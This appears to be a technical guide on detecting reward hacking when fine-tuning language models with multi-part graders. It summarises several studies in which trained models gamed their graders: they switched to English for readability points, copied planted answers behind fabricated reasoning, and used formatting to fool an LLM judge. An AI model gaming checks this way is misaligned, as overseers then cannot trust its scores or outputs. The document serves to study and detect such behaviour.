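
Sub-scores with equal weights can contribute very different amounts to the variance of the total score. OpenAI's instructions for grading the explanation describe five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Suppose half the answers to a question have the right label, and the explanation scores are evenly split between 0.5 and 0.75, regardless of the label. The label score has a variance of 0.25, and the explanation score has a variance of about 0.016. The explanation has half the weight but contributes only 6% of the variance, so training will mostly improve the label.

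A customer can't calculate these shares from the averages OpenAI publishes. But a pass/fail sub-score whose average is close to 0 or 1 varies little within groups, so it has little influence unless its weight is large.

### Easy sub-scores rise first

Suppose a grader gives equal weight to two independent pass/fail sub-scores, style and correctness. If half of the untrained model's answers pass on style and 5% pass on correctness, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0475, so style supplies 0.25/0.2975, or 84%, of the reward variance. With eight answers per prompt, about two thirds of groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups GRPO's training signal comes only from style.

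The equations for a single binary grader extend to this case, with the weight as an extra factor. The variance enters them twice, so the style pass rate at first rises about 28 times as fast as the correctness pass rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes both speeds by the same factor, so the table holds with or without that step.

| Correctness | Style | Style's share of the variance |
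|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 88% | 53% |
| 20% | 93% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 16% |
| 90% | 97% | 25% |

On a dashboard, style would rise quickly and level off while correctness barely moved. As reward first rises from 0.28 to 0.49, nearly 90% of the gain comes from style. There is no exploit in this example, and correctness catches up once style has little variance left. When one sub-score rises before another, it is usually because the first is easier to learn. For example, a model learning to call tools will probably name the right function before it gets the arguments right, just as it usually learns the output format before the task.

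Changing the weights has less effect than one might expect. If style had half the weight of correctness, style would still be at 89% when correctness reached 50%. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of weights by training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with two sub-scores, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to AIME, a competition exam, ran over the limit. Overlong answers became clearly more common only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

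### One sub-score rises while another stays flat

A flat sub-score may simply not have started to rise yet. If correctness in the example began at 0.1% instead of 5%, style would reach 99.9% before correctness reached 1%. A customer would see one complete S-curve and one flat line, even though the model was not exploiting the grader.

The grader for the flat sub-score may also be at fault. OpenAI's grader documentation warns that an exact string check on a tool call's arguments can fail a correct answer that gives `1` instead of `1.0`. If the model always writes `1`, the sub-score stays at zero even if its tool calls improve.

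A third cause is a difference in scale between sub-scores. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. In one variant of GRPO, they left out the division by the group's standard deviation. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark rose from 17.9% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted answers, which looks easier to improve, fell from 4.7% to 0%. With the division, 76% of answers had the right format. This is probably because the division gives groups whose answers differ only in format as much weight as other groups, while without it the much larger differences in correctness dominate training.

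In the security questionnaire, the label score can rise while the explanation score stays flat because the model has learned to answer "yes, no, needs review". To judge how suspicious this is, the customer can calculate how much the explanation score should have risen. Suppose the untrained model's answers to the same question average 0.7 for explanation when the label is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. If the share of right labels climbs from 50% to 95% because the model reads the policy better, the average explanation score should rise from 0.55 to about 0.69. If it stays at 0.55, the new right labels probably come from something other than better reading.

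This calculation has to compare answers to the same prompt. Across a whole dataset, label and explanation scores may rise together only because some questions are easier, and that correlation wouldn't predict what happens when the model improves. The calculation also doesn't help with sub-scores that measure unrelated things, such as correctness and politeness, because there is no reason to expect them to move together.

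### Correctness falls while the reward rises

A fall in correctness is more serious, because difficulty alone can't explain it. To a first approximation, training pushes a sub-score down only if its covariance with the total reward is negative. For a pass/fail correctness score, this means correct answers have a lower average total reward than the group as a whole.

The weights determine whether an answer with the wrong email address can outscore one with the right email. OpenAI's example grader averages an exact check on the email with a looser score for a name. An answer with the wrong email earns at most 0.5, and one with the right email earns at least 0.5, so the wrong email can't win. If the email check had a weight of only 0.3, an answer with a perfect name and the wrong email would earn 0.7, while one with the right email and a useless name would earn 0.3. Training could then teach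 the model to get the email wrong, if it rarely got both the name and the email right in the same answer.

Correctness can also fall when the weights prevent a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one. Liu and colleagues met this condition by giving correctness and length equal weights in a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. The length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps, and correctness fell over the same period before recovering. The model had probably learned to reason less on every problem, and so answered fewer of them correctly.

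After 500 steps, that model solved 23.1% of AIME problems, down from 29.8% before training. The share of its answers over the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8%, and its accuracy rose on three of the other four maths benchmarks. Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking when the model favours the easier objective like this. But the length score was meant to shorten answers, and it did, so the result is better described as a trade-off that the reward encouraged.

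Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) report cases of both kinds in *MO-GRPO*. They trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, and two of them to translate into Chinese. The reward added a readability score to BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy. Under ordinary GRPO, readability improved and BLEURT fell in all five runs. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. The last two columns of the table show results for a modified method that puts the sub-scores on a common scale.

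| Model and language | BLEURT, untrained | BLEURT, GRPO | Preferred to untrained, GRPO | BLEURT, common scale | Preferred to untrained, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66 | 0.62 | 66% | 0.69 | 77% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67 | 0.65 | 53% | 0.67 | 89% |
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65 | 0.60 | 36% | 0.66 | 69% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 | 54% | 0.73 | 68% |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.69 | 0.62 | 33% | 0.71 | 72% |

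The Llama model trained on Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. This is an exploit, since a customer who asks for readable Japanese does not want simple English. In the Chinese task, the share of Llama's answers that were not in Chinese rose from 15% before training to 69% after. Sarashina's BLEURT score fell nearly as much as the Japanese-trained Llama's, but the judge preferred the trained Sarashina's translations to the untrained model's two thirds of the time.

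A falling accuracy score is therefore strong evidence that the total no longer tracks accuracy, but not that the model has become worse overall. To tell an exploit from a trade-off, the customer has to read answers that gained on the rising sub-score and check whether they have the quality it was meant to measure. Sarashina's result doesn't prove that it became a better translator either, because Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings and a judge that rewards readability may not fully penalize a loss of accuracy.

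### A search agent that lost accuracy

The most detailed account of diverging sub-scores comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Some of the questions needed several searches. The model had stopped improving when correctness was the only reward, and a model can also answer from memory without searching at all. Verma therefore added rewards and penalties for the way it searched:

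| Sub-score | What it measured | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | Overlap of words between the answer and the reference | Adds up to 1 |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between search queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracts |

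The total was a weighted sum, so a model that answered wrongly could still earn points for grounding and avoid penalties by searching little. At step 500 the run looked healthy, with the reward rising and the model's answers exactly matching the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50 and 88% of answers counted as grounded, but the exact-match rate had fallen to 19.9%.

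At step 1,302 the training score collapsed too, as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma first suspected the limit and doubled it, but the training score collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the form of the reward was the cause, and that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit to a different combination of sub-scores.

The text and the results table differ on when reward and accuracy separated. The text puts it at step 1,302, but the table shows accuracy already down almost seven points at step 1,000. The table's timing is more plausible, because the reward had stopped rising by step 1,302. The text also describes a model that searched a lot to look diligent, but the table shows about one search per question at step 1,000. Since every search was penalized, searching once and reusing words from the retrieved passage in the answer would earn the grounding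 points with little penalty. This strategy would also fail on questions that need two facts from different pages.

Verma's table also omits the F1 sub-score. The accuracy that fell was exact match on held-out questions, a stricter measure on different data. F1 gives partial credit, so it could have held steady or even risen in training while exact match fell. The case is therefore good evidence that a weighted sum can reward the wrong behaviour, but it does not show that the per-grader curves on a hosted dashboard would have revealed the problem.

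The numbers are uncertain. Verma's chapter on the collapse gives one timeline but not the number of seeds or test questions. Early in the project, Verma judged checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset. With six datasets of that size, a fall of 6.9 points would be less than two standard errors. Evaluation settings also mattered. Two later evaluations of the same checkpoint, from a different version of the agent, each used 500 questions per dataset and gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. This gap is larger than the fall in the collapsing run, and Verma has not found its cause.

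### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to make the behaviour scores depend on correctness:

`R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − action penalty)`

Each term in the brackets keeps its own weight. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor in front of the brackets, which Verma calls a gate, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so that answer gets no reward for being grounded or economical. The gate is 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

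Verma reports that the exploitation stopped once the gate was in place. The gate's exact contribution is less certain, because the best version of the agent also used Clip-Cov, which slows the fall in entropy by limiting updates to certain tokens. When Verma tested the plain sum again, the run declined but did not collapse. A run with F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, and the model made many needless searches. Verma thinks the gate improves what the model learns rather than preventing collapse. Verma also estimates that the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take about 16 runs of each.

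The gate has two drawbacks. It blocks reward for behaviour if the model almost never answers correctly, so training gets no more signal than before. It also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a malformed tool call goes unpenalised if the answer is wrong. In a later chapter, Verma recommends leaving penalties for format and safety outside the gate.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler gate in their maths experiment, which rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. With ordinary GRPO, adding the gate raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model's 55.4%, and raised the share of overlong answers from 2% to 29%. Correctness fell less at the start of training, so a gate also makes the sub-score curves easier to interpret.

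OpenAI's formulas allow multiplication, so a customer could write the questionnaire's reward as `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * compliant * explanation`. A good explanation under a wrong label would then earn nothing. This only works if the `compliant` sub-score is reliable. With the loose label check, the answer "yes, no, needs review" passes on every question, so the explanation score always counts.

### Putting sub-scores on a common scale

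Ichihara and colleagues trace the problem to unequal variances. They prove that, in large groups, an independent sub-score's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals the standard deviation of the weighted sub-score divided by that of the total. In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.92 for style and 0.40 for correctness. In their Japanese runs with Sarashina, readability always varied more than BLEURT, so GRPO mostly improved readability.

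The MO-GRPO method subtracts the group mean from each sub-score and divides by its standard deviation before adding the sub-scores together. If the sub-scores are independent, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, which is 1/√2, or 0.71, when there are two. The table of translation results shows that BLEURT no longer fell below the untrained model's level in any run, and that the judge preferred all five trained models to the untrained ones.

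Putting sub-scores on a common scale does not repair a flawed one, though. Ichihara and colleagues also added a heavy penalty for answers that were not in Chinese. With this penalty, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's answers were not in Chinese, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74.0%, so fixing the readability score achieved almost everything that rescaling did.

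Liu and colleagues' GDPO is nearly the same method, with a second normalisation over the whole batch. Compared with GRPO, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs on the tool-calling task from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. It also raised the smaller maths model's AIME score from 23.1% to 29.4%. The length score still saturated within about 100 steps. Likewise, in the two-part example, style initially rises 12 times as fast as the other sub-score under equal scaling, down from 28 times. A customer using such a method should still expect the easy sub-score to rise first.

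Equal scaling can also cause the model to learn very little when the sub-scores conflict. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a score for keeping to the length of a reference. The Qwen model's reward-model score went from 5.55 to 5.51, and its length score went from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome because neither objective suffered, but few customers would pay for such a small change. They also concede that equal influence is wrong when one objective matters more or one grader is less reliable.

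Verma tried a per-component method on the search agent that shares the name GDPO with NVIDIA's but is a separate implementation. Verma abandoned it after four versions, none of which beat the gated reward. One crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and another had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma blames the correlation between sub-scores, because a thorough search improves grounding but also raises cost, so the separate signals partly cancel.

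The loss of emphasis on correctness seems at least as important, since correctness is only one of five equally scaled sub-scores and three of the others are penalties. The four runs are also weak evidence against the approach in general, given the crash and the lack of memory. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's method to train another search agent and gives each normalised sub-score its own weight, which would let correctness keep a larger role.

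Customers of a hosted service can't change how it computes advantages, but they can choose the weights. Ichihara and colleagues found that fixed scales, measured in advance on older translation data, worked almost as well as rescaling within each group. A customer can do something similar by sampling the untrained model and dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its sub-score. For the example with style and correctness, this gives weights of about 0.3 and 0.7. Each standard deviation should be measured across answers to the same prompt, using prompts like those in the training set, because Ichihara and colleagues found that the deviations differed between kinds of text.

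### Exploits that the sub-scores do not reveal

If the model exploits every sub-score, all the curves rise together. In the questionnaire, the model could combine the catch-all label with an explanation that fits any question, such as a remark that the policy addresses the matter and someone should confirm the details. If the grading model gives this explanation 0.5 and honest explanations had averaged 0.4, both sub-scores rise. This is more likely when one model grades several sub-scores, since a confident tone might raise all of them.

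Averages can also hide a change in how often the same answer succeeds on both measures. Suppose 60% of answers have the right label and 60% have a good explanation. The share with both could be anything from 20% to 60%. If that share fell from 50% to 20%, far fewer answers would be usable, but the two averages and their equally weighted total would stay the same.

Some graders combine several criteria internally and report only one score. OpenAI's model grader returns a single number, along with written reasoning steps, even if its instructions contain a detailed rubric, as they did in the medical example. A Python grader that adds up several checks also returns only the total, and it can't send the separate results elsewhere because OpenAI gives it no network access.

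A customer can avoid this by giving each criterion its own grader within the multi-grader, so that each has its own curve. This requires more calls to the grading model. In the real job whose record OpenAI publishes, one model grader used about 190,000 tokens to grade the training answers from a single step. Four graders with prompts of similar length would use about 760,000.

Some services may also let a customer record a sub-score without training on it, by giving it a weight of zero. In OpenAI's syntax the formula might be `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation + 0 * strict_label`, where `compliant` is the loose check and `strict_label` requires an exact match. A model that learned to use the catch-all label would push `compliant` towards 1 and `strict_label` towards 0. OpenAI's documentation does not discuss zero weights, so a customer may want to submit the configuration to its grader-validation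 endpoint before starting a job. Customers who write their own training loop can log the extra score directly.

Measures of behaviour are worth including at zero weight because they may change before the reward does. In Verma's four failed per-component runs, the number of turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but that threshold comes from these runs alone.

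A zero weight removes the direct incentive to exploit a sub-score, but the sub-score can still be wrong. If the zero-weight grader is the same model as the training grader with slightly different instructions, an answer that exploits one will often exploit the other. An exact check or a calculation that uses different information is more likely to diverge from the training reward when the model being trained finds an exploit.

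## Gaps between training reward and a second measure

All four signatures can have harmless causes, and the training grader's scores alone can't rule them out. According to the proof by Moya and colleagues, a run that exploits the grader and one that doesn't can leave identical training records. A second curve can distinguish them only if it measures something the training reward misses. A customer can produce this curve by scoring new prompts, using a different grader, or doing both, and these choices detect different problems.

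### What each comparison can detect

Two models can both have a training reward of 0.90 and an average score of 0.60 from experts who read their answers to new prompts, even though one has found an exploit that works on any prompt and the other has memorised the right answers to its training prompts.

| Who scores which prompts | Exploiting model | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader, training prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
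| Training grader, new prompts | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Experts, training prompts | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Experts, new prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the customer changes only the prompts, as hosted services do with their validation reward, the overfitted model's score drops and the exploiting model's barely changes. If the customer changes only the grader, the exploiting model's score drops instead, because an expert will accept memorised correct answers but not an exploit. Changing both at once produces a gap of 0.30 for either model, so the customer can't tell overfitting from exploitation.

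A customer who has expert scores on new prompts can still find the cause, because the validation reward splits the gap in two:

`training reward − expert score = (training reward − validation reward) + (validation reward − expert score)`

Training reward exceeds validation reward by 0.02 for the exploiting model and 0.28 for the overfitted one. Validation reward exceeds the expert score by 0.28 for the exploiting model and 0.02 for the overfitted one. This second difference is most precise when the grader and the experts score the same answers, because random variation in which prompts and answers were sampled then cancels.

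The split misclassifies one kind of exploit as overfitting. A model that has memorised incorrect reference answers loses its advantage on new prompts, and an expert would have to read its answers to the training prompts to notice that they are wrong. The new prompts also need to be a random sample from the same source as the training prompts, because harder prompts would produce a gap before training starts.

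### Rising reward and falling quality

The familiar plot of exploitation, in which one curve keeps rising while another turns down, goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the answers with both. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In the reinforcement learning runs the gold score followed

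`R = d(α − β ln d)`

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Before the peak both curves rise, so early agreement between a grader and a second measure is no guarantee that they will agree later.

Later work on checkable tasks found the same pattern with some graders but not others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared graders for maths answers, keeping everything else the same. At every checkpoint the trained model answered 1,000 training prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers as an independent judge. When the training grader was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for checking answers, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores after about 450 iterations, and GPT-4o's scores fell steeply towards the end. The other graders stayed close to GPT-4o throughout. With 1,000 answers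 the standard error of each pass rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a modest gap would have been visible.

This doesn't make every rule-based grader safe. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score exactly. The model decides whether a policy authorises a request and cites its reasons, and the program lists every minimal set of reasons that would justify the decision. Arunkumar V weakened the grader in seven ways and trained a model against each version. One version checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient. Adding reasons can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. This grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

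The true scores come from only 96 held-out episodes, so each could have a standard error of almost 0.05, and some of the fall may be chance. The 0.27 gap between the two final scores is much too large to be chance. Arunkumar V could also predict how a run would go wrong by auditing the grader before training and doing a short pilot run to see how often the reward saturated.

Model graders that follow a rubric produce smaller but persistent gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. On an untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel 76 to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the reward it gave on the evaluation set rose sharply in both fields, while the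 panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The gap was smaller with GPT-OSS-120B, but throughout training the panel rejected some of the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit.

Looking only at newly credited criteria is a good idea because it leaves out disagreements that existed before training. Checking the grader before training isn't enough, because an agreement rate of 80% describes an untrained model's answers, and training then favours whichever answers the grader overrates.

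Microsoft advises customers to start with its cheapest grader, GPT-4.1-nano, and to keep GPT-4.1 for complex rubrics and production grading. Customers who follow this advice could use GPT-4.1 to regrade a sample of answers from each checkpoint. This would catch errors that only GPT-4.1-nano makes, though the two models may well share others.

An evaluation that looks independent can fail if it shares the training grader's errors. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and tested on a different dataset, SimpleQA. Around step 400, judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Yet only 6.7% of the answers judged correct, or roughly 6% of all answers, contained the reference answer, so the model had hardly improved at answering the questions. It had adopted a style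 with headers, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. The test questions were new, but the judge that scored them had the same weakness the model had learned to exploit. Searching the answers for the reference text, which takes almost no compute, exposed the problem.

An independent measure can also guide training. Moya and colleagues used audits of the model's answers to correct its updates, which reversed the fall in correctness in their language model experiment. A customer who does this should keep part of the audit out of training, because a score that guides training may develop the same problems as the original reward.

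### Loopholes in the training prompts

The comparisons so far assume that the flaw is in the grader. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts that themselves contained a loophole. They propose detecting exploitation from the model's gradients, but their training and test curves are useful without that method.

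The first experiment used BigMath, a large collection of maths problems, with the correct answer planted in each prompt and disguised as a problem number. The grader checked the final answer and had no flaw. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the planted number and to write plausible reasoning that led up to it. Training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stagnated.

One study measured true accuracy by giving the model each problem twice, once with the right answer planted and once with a wrong one, and counting the problem as solved only if the model was correct both times. It used the same method for programming problems.

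| Task and model | Accuracy with the right answer planted | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath, step 10 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| BigMath, after full training | 67.9% | 5.7% |
| BigMath, trained on clean prompts | – | 48.4% |
| Code, step 20 | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| Code, after full training | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Code, trained on clean prompts | – | 36.5% |

An ordinary validation set, split at random from the BigMath prompts, would not have revealed this exploit because its prompts would also have contained planted answers. Validation accuracy would have risen along with training accuracy, much like the 67.9% in the table. The test curve revealed the exploit because the test prompts lacked a usable hint. Removing a shortcut from the test prompts therefore works like changing the grader, but only customers who already suspect the shortcut will know to remove it.

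The two accuracy columns are on different scales. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time without copying gets it right twice in a row only 49% of the time, so some gap would exist anyway. The gap's growth on BigMath, from 11.5 to 62.2 points, is harder to explain without copying.

On the programming problems, true accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance with 271 test problems. A customer watching only that curve would have concluded that training had no effect. But the same model reached 36.5% in the clean run, where it had no hints to copy, so the loophole reduced the accuracy gained from training.

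The second experiment used a loophole that nobody had planted. AR-LSAT consists of multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test, and a model can earn the reward by picking the right option even if its reasoning is faulty. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions. Training accuracy again climbed well above test accuracy. By step 30, the share of responses that GPT-5 classified as reward hacking after reading their reasoning had reached 78.3%.

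Guessing does not explain this gap well. With five options, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time on both training and test questions, and skill at eliminating bad options would also carry over to the test. The gap suggests that the model overfit by learning something specific to the training questions. Test accuracy went from 45.6% at an early checkpoint to 44.3%, a difference of three questions out of 230, which is little evidence that further training did damage.

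The evidence of exploitation on AR-LSAT therefore comes from GPT-5's reading of the answers. GPT-5 was told to fail any reasoning with a material error, a missed case or an unjustified leap, so some of the 78.3% may be genuine attempts with flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right option. OpenAI recommends avoiding this problem by making tasks "guess-proof", for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The security questionnaire would not be guess-proof because it has only three labels.

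### Normalised progress and the rate ratio

A different approach is to compare the shapes of two curves and disregard their heights. Ghosh and colleagues did this for their grade-school maths runs. They fitted their three-phase law separately to the training reward and the evaluation reward, and converted each into progress:

`u(t) = (R(t) − R_0) / (R_inf − R_0)`

Ghosh and colleagues measured each reward's progress from 0 at its fitted starting value to 1 at its fitted plateau, and plotted evaluation progress against training progress. Points lie on the diagonal when both rewards have completed the same fraction of their gains. When evaluation lags behind training, the points fall below the diagonal, and they interpret this lag as reward hacking.

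They also compared speeds. When a reward approaches its plateau exponentially, −ln(R_inf − R(t)) rises in a straight line, and the slope λ is the rate of approach. They estimated λ for both curves over a moving window covering 45% of the evaluation period and calculated

`ρ = λ_eval / |λ_train|`

A ratio near 1 means the two rewards are approaching their plateaus equally fast. A ratio near 0 means evaluation reward has stalled while training reward is still improving.

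With groups of 4, the Nemotron and DeepSeek chat models showed "the hacking signature", in which their points lay well below the diagonal and ρ stayed under 1 throughout. With groups of 16, runs moved closer to the diagonal, and the third model's ratio was about 1 for the middle 80% of training.

Exploitation probably doesn't explain the gap. Evaluation used the same kind of answer check as training, but on held-out problems, so an exploit that worked on every problem would have raised both curves.

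Results on other maths benchmarks support the same conclusion. With groups of 4, the DeepSeek model solved a larger share of problems on a single attempt on seven of eight benchmarks and the Nemotron model on five, and neither got worse on any. On GSM-Plus, the benchmark closest to the training data, the suspect DeepSeek runs rose from 25.6% to 40.3%, while the runs with groups of 16 reached only 30.8%. An exploit of the answer check could have carried over to these benchmarks, but it should then also have raised scores on hard competition problems, which stayed at or near zero.

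Overfitting seems an unlikely explanation for the gap, although this comparison could at least detect it. The models made only two passes through the training problems, and the gap was smaller with groups of 16 than with groups of 4. Larger groups should cause at least as much memorisation, because they give a model four times as many attempts at each problem. Exploitation doesn't easily explain the effect of group size either, since Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier with more answers per prompt.

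Noise and poor curve fits seem the best remaining explanation. At groups of 4, the three-phase law fitted the evaluation curves of the two suspect models with an R² of only about 0.55 to 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues call this a logging artifact. They recorded evaluation only every 100 steps, which left too few points to determine three parameters. The progress plot and the rate ratio both depend on the fitted plateau, so a bad fit can create the signature.

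For example, suppose evaluation reward rises from 0.30 towards a true plateau of 0.50, exactly in step with training reward. When it reaches 0.48, it has made 90% of its gain. If the fit wrongly puts the plateau at 0.60, the calculated progress is only 60%, well below the diagonal. The distance to the plateau appears to shrink from 0.30 to 0.12, instead of from 0.20 to 0.02. The estimated rate is therefore ln 2.5 / ln 10 ≈ 0.4 of the true rate, so ρ is estimated as 0.4 instead of 1.

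The method can also miss a real problem, because normalising removes the size of the gains. If training reward climbs from 0.20 to 0.90 while evaluation reward climbs from 0.20 to 0.40 at the same rate, every point lies on the diagonal and ρ is 1. Progress can even look healthy when quality falls. A score that declines from 0.70 to a plateau of 0.60 has a negative total gain, so as it drops, its progress goes from 0 to 1. (The rate ratio fails in that case, because it requires the logarithm of a negative number.)

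Once the training reward saturates, λ_train approaches zero and the ratio is undefined. Noise will also push some rewards above the fitted plateau, where the logarithm is undefined. Ghosh and colleagues treat the large spikes late in training as numerical artifacts and rely on the middle of the run. The ratio is therefore not useful during the long plateau where many jobs spend most of their steps. A plot of the two rewards avoids these problems, and it could provide evidence about exploitation if the second reward came from an independent measure instead of the same answer check.

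### Is a gap above 0.10 a warning?

The Microsoft instructions that SkillsMP reposts for AI assistants treat a gap of more than 0.10 between training and validation as a symptom of reward hacking. They call reward hacking "guaranteed" if the training and evaluation graders differ, and cite an experiment with a gap of at least 0.24, in which the training grader was a Python program that analysed code structure and the judge was a language model. Microsoft's own guidance from April 2026 recommends held-out evaluation sets but gives no threshold.

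The rule combines two different comparisons. If the same grader scores both sets of prompts, a gap of 0.10 is a sign of overfitting or of a difference between the prompts. If the graders differ, the gap also depends on how strict each one is. For example, a structural check might pass any program that contains the right functions, whereas a judge with a five-level scale rarely gives full marks, so their scores would differ even for honest work.

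The table shows how much this matters in three hypothetical cases where the training grader is a pass/fail check whose pass rate rises from 0.60 to 0.90. In the first, the judge's average score is 0.24 below the pass rate both before and after the rise. In the other two, the judge gives an average of 0.70 to honest answers that pass and 0.20 to all other answers, including exploits.

| What happened | Judge, before | Judge, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
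|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest learning, judge marks 0.24 lower | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Honest learning, judge uses a narrower range | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All new passes are exploits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The final gap exceeds 0.10 in every row, so the rule would flag all three cases. The change in the gap is more informative, because it is zero in the first row, where the graders differ only by a constant, and largest where the model exploits the check. The reported gap of 0.24 could come from either of the cases without exploitation, so it is not evidence of exploitation without the gap before training.

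The middle row is a reason not to apply a fixed threshold to the change either. There the gap grows by 0.15 because the judge's scores cover a narrower range than the check's. If the judge averages a on answers that pass and b on answers that fail, and the pass rate is p, honest learning should give a judge's score of about

`a·p + b(1 − p)`

A customer can measure a and b on the untrained model's answers and compare the judge's later scores with this prediction. In the last row, the prediction is 0.65 but the actual score is 0.50. Equivalently, the customer can track the judge's average score on passing answers alone, which stays at 0.70 with honest learning and falls to 0.53 with the exploit. A slight decline would be normal, because the newest passing answers are often to harder prompts and may be weaker.

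The gap between training and validation reward also varies by chance. Microsoft's service averages the validation reward over five answers per prompt by default, and customers can choose any number from 1 to 10. Sampling more answers doesn't compensate for having few prompts. If average scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 across prompts, and scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, the validation mean for 20 prompts has a standard error of 0.08. Adding the noise in a training step with 32 prompts brings the standard error of the gap to about 0.10, as large as the threshold. With 200 validation prompts, and training reward averaged over ten steps, the gap's standard error falls to about 0.03.

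In OpenAI's example job record, the validation reward was 0.255 higher than the training reward. This gap is probably due to different prompts and a small validation sample rather than overfitting or exploitation.

The instructions recommend closing the gap by using identical grading logic for training and evaluation. Training with the evaluation judge makes sense if it is the better grader. But both curves then come from one grader again, so the customer needs another independent measure, such as expert ratings of a hundred answers from before training and a hundred from the final checkpoint, on the same prompts.

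## How often the signatures miss exploitation or raise false alarms

Measuring how often the signatures are wrong requires runs with and without exploitation, labeled independently of the curves. A signature's detection rate is the share of runs with exploitation that show the signature, and its false-alarm rate is the share of runs without exploitation that show it. No published study appears to have measured either rate for any of the four signatures in language model training.

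### The closest measurements

The nearest attempt comes from video games and simulated robots. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts. One detector, which resembles the signatures, reduces an episode's rewards to ten numbers, including the mean, variance, trend and count of sudden changes larger than three standard deviations, and flags episodes whose numbers look unusual. Together, the six detectors caught 81.7% of the exploiting episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged involved exploitation.

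These figures are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on a hosted job, because each episode is one game or simulated task rather than a training run. Two of the six detectors also compare the reward with the true objective, which a customer watching a reward curve can't see. The false-alarm rate depends on how common exploitation was. The detectors raised false alarms on about 6% of honest episodes if a fifth of all episodes were exploits, and on about 23% if half were.

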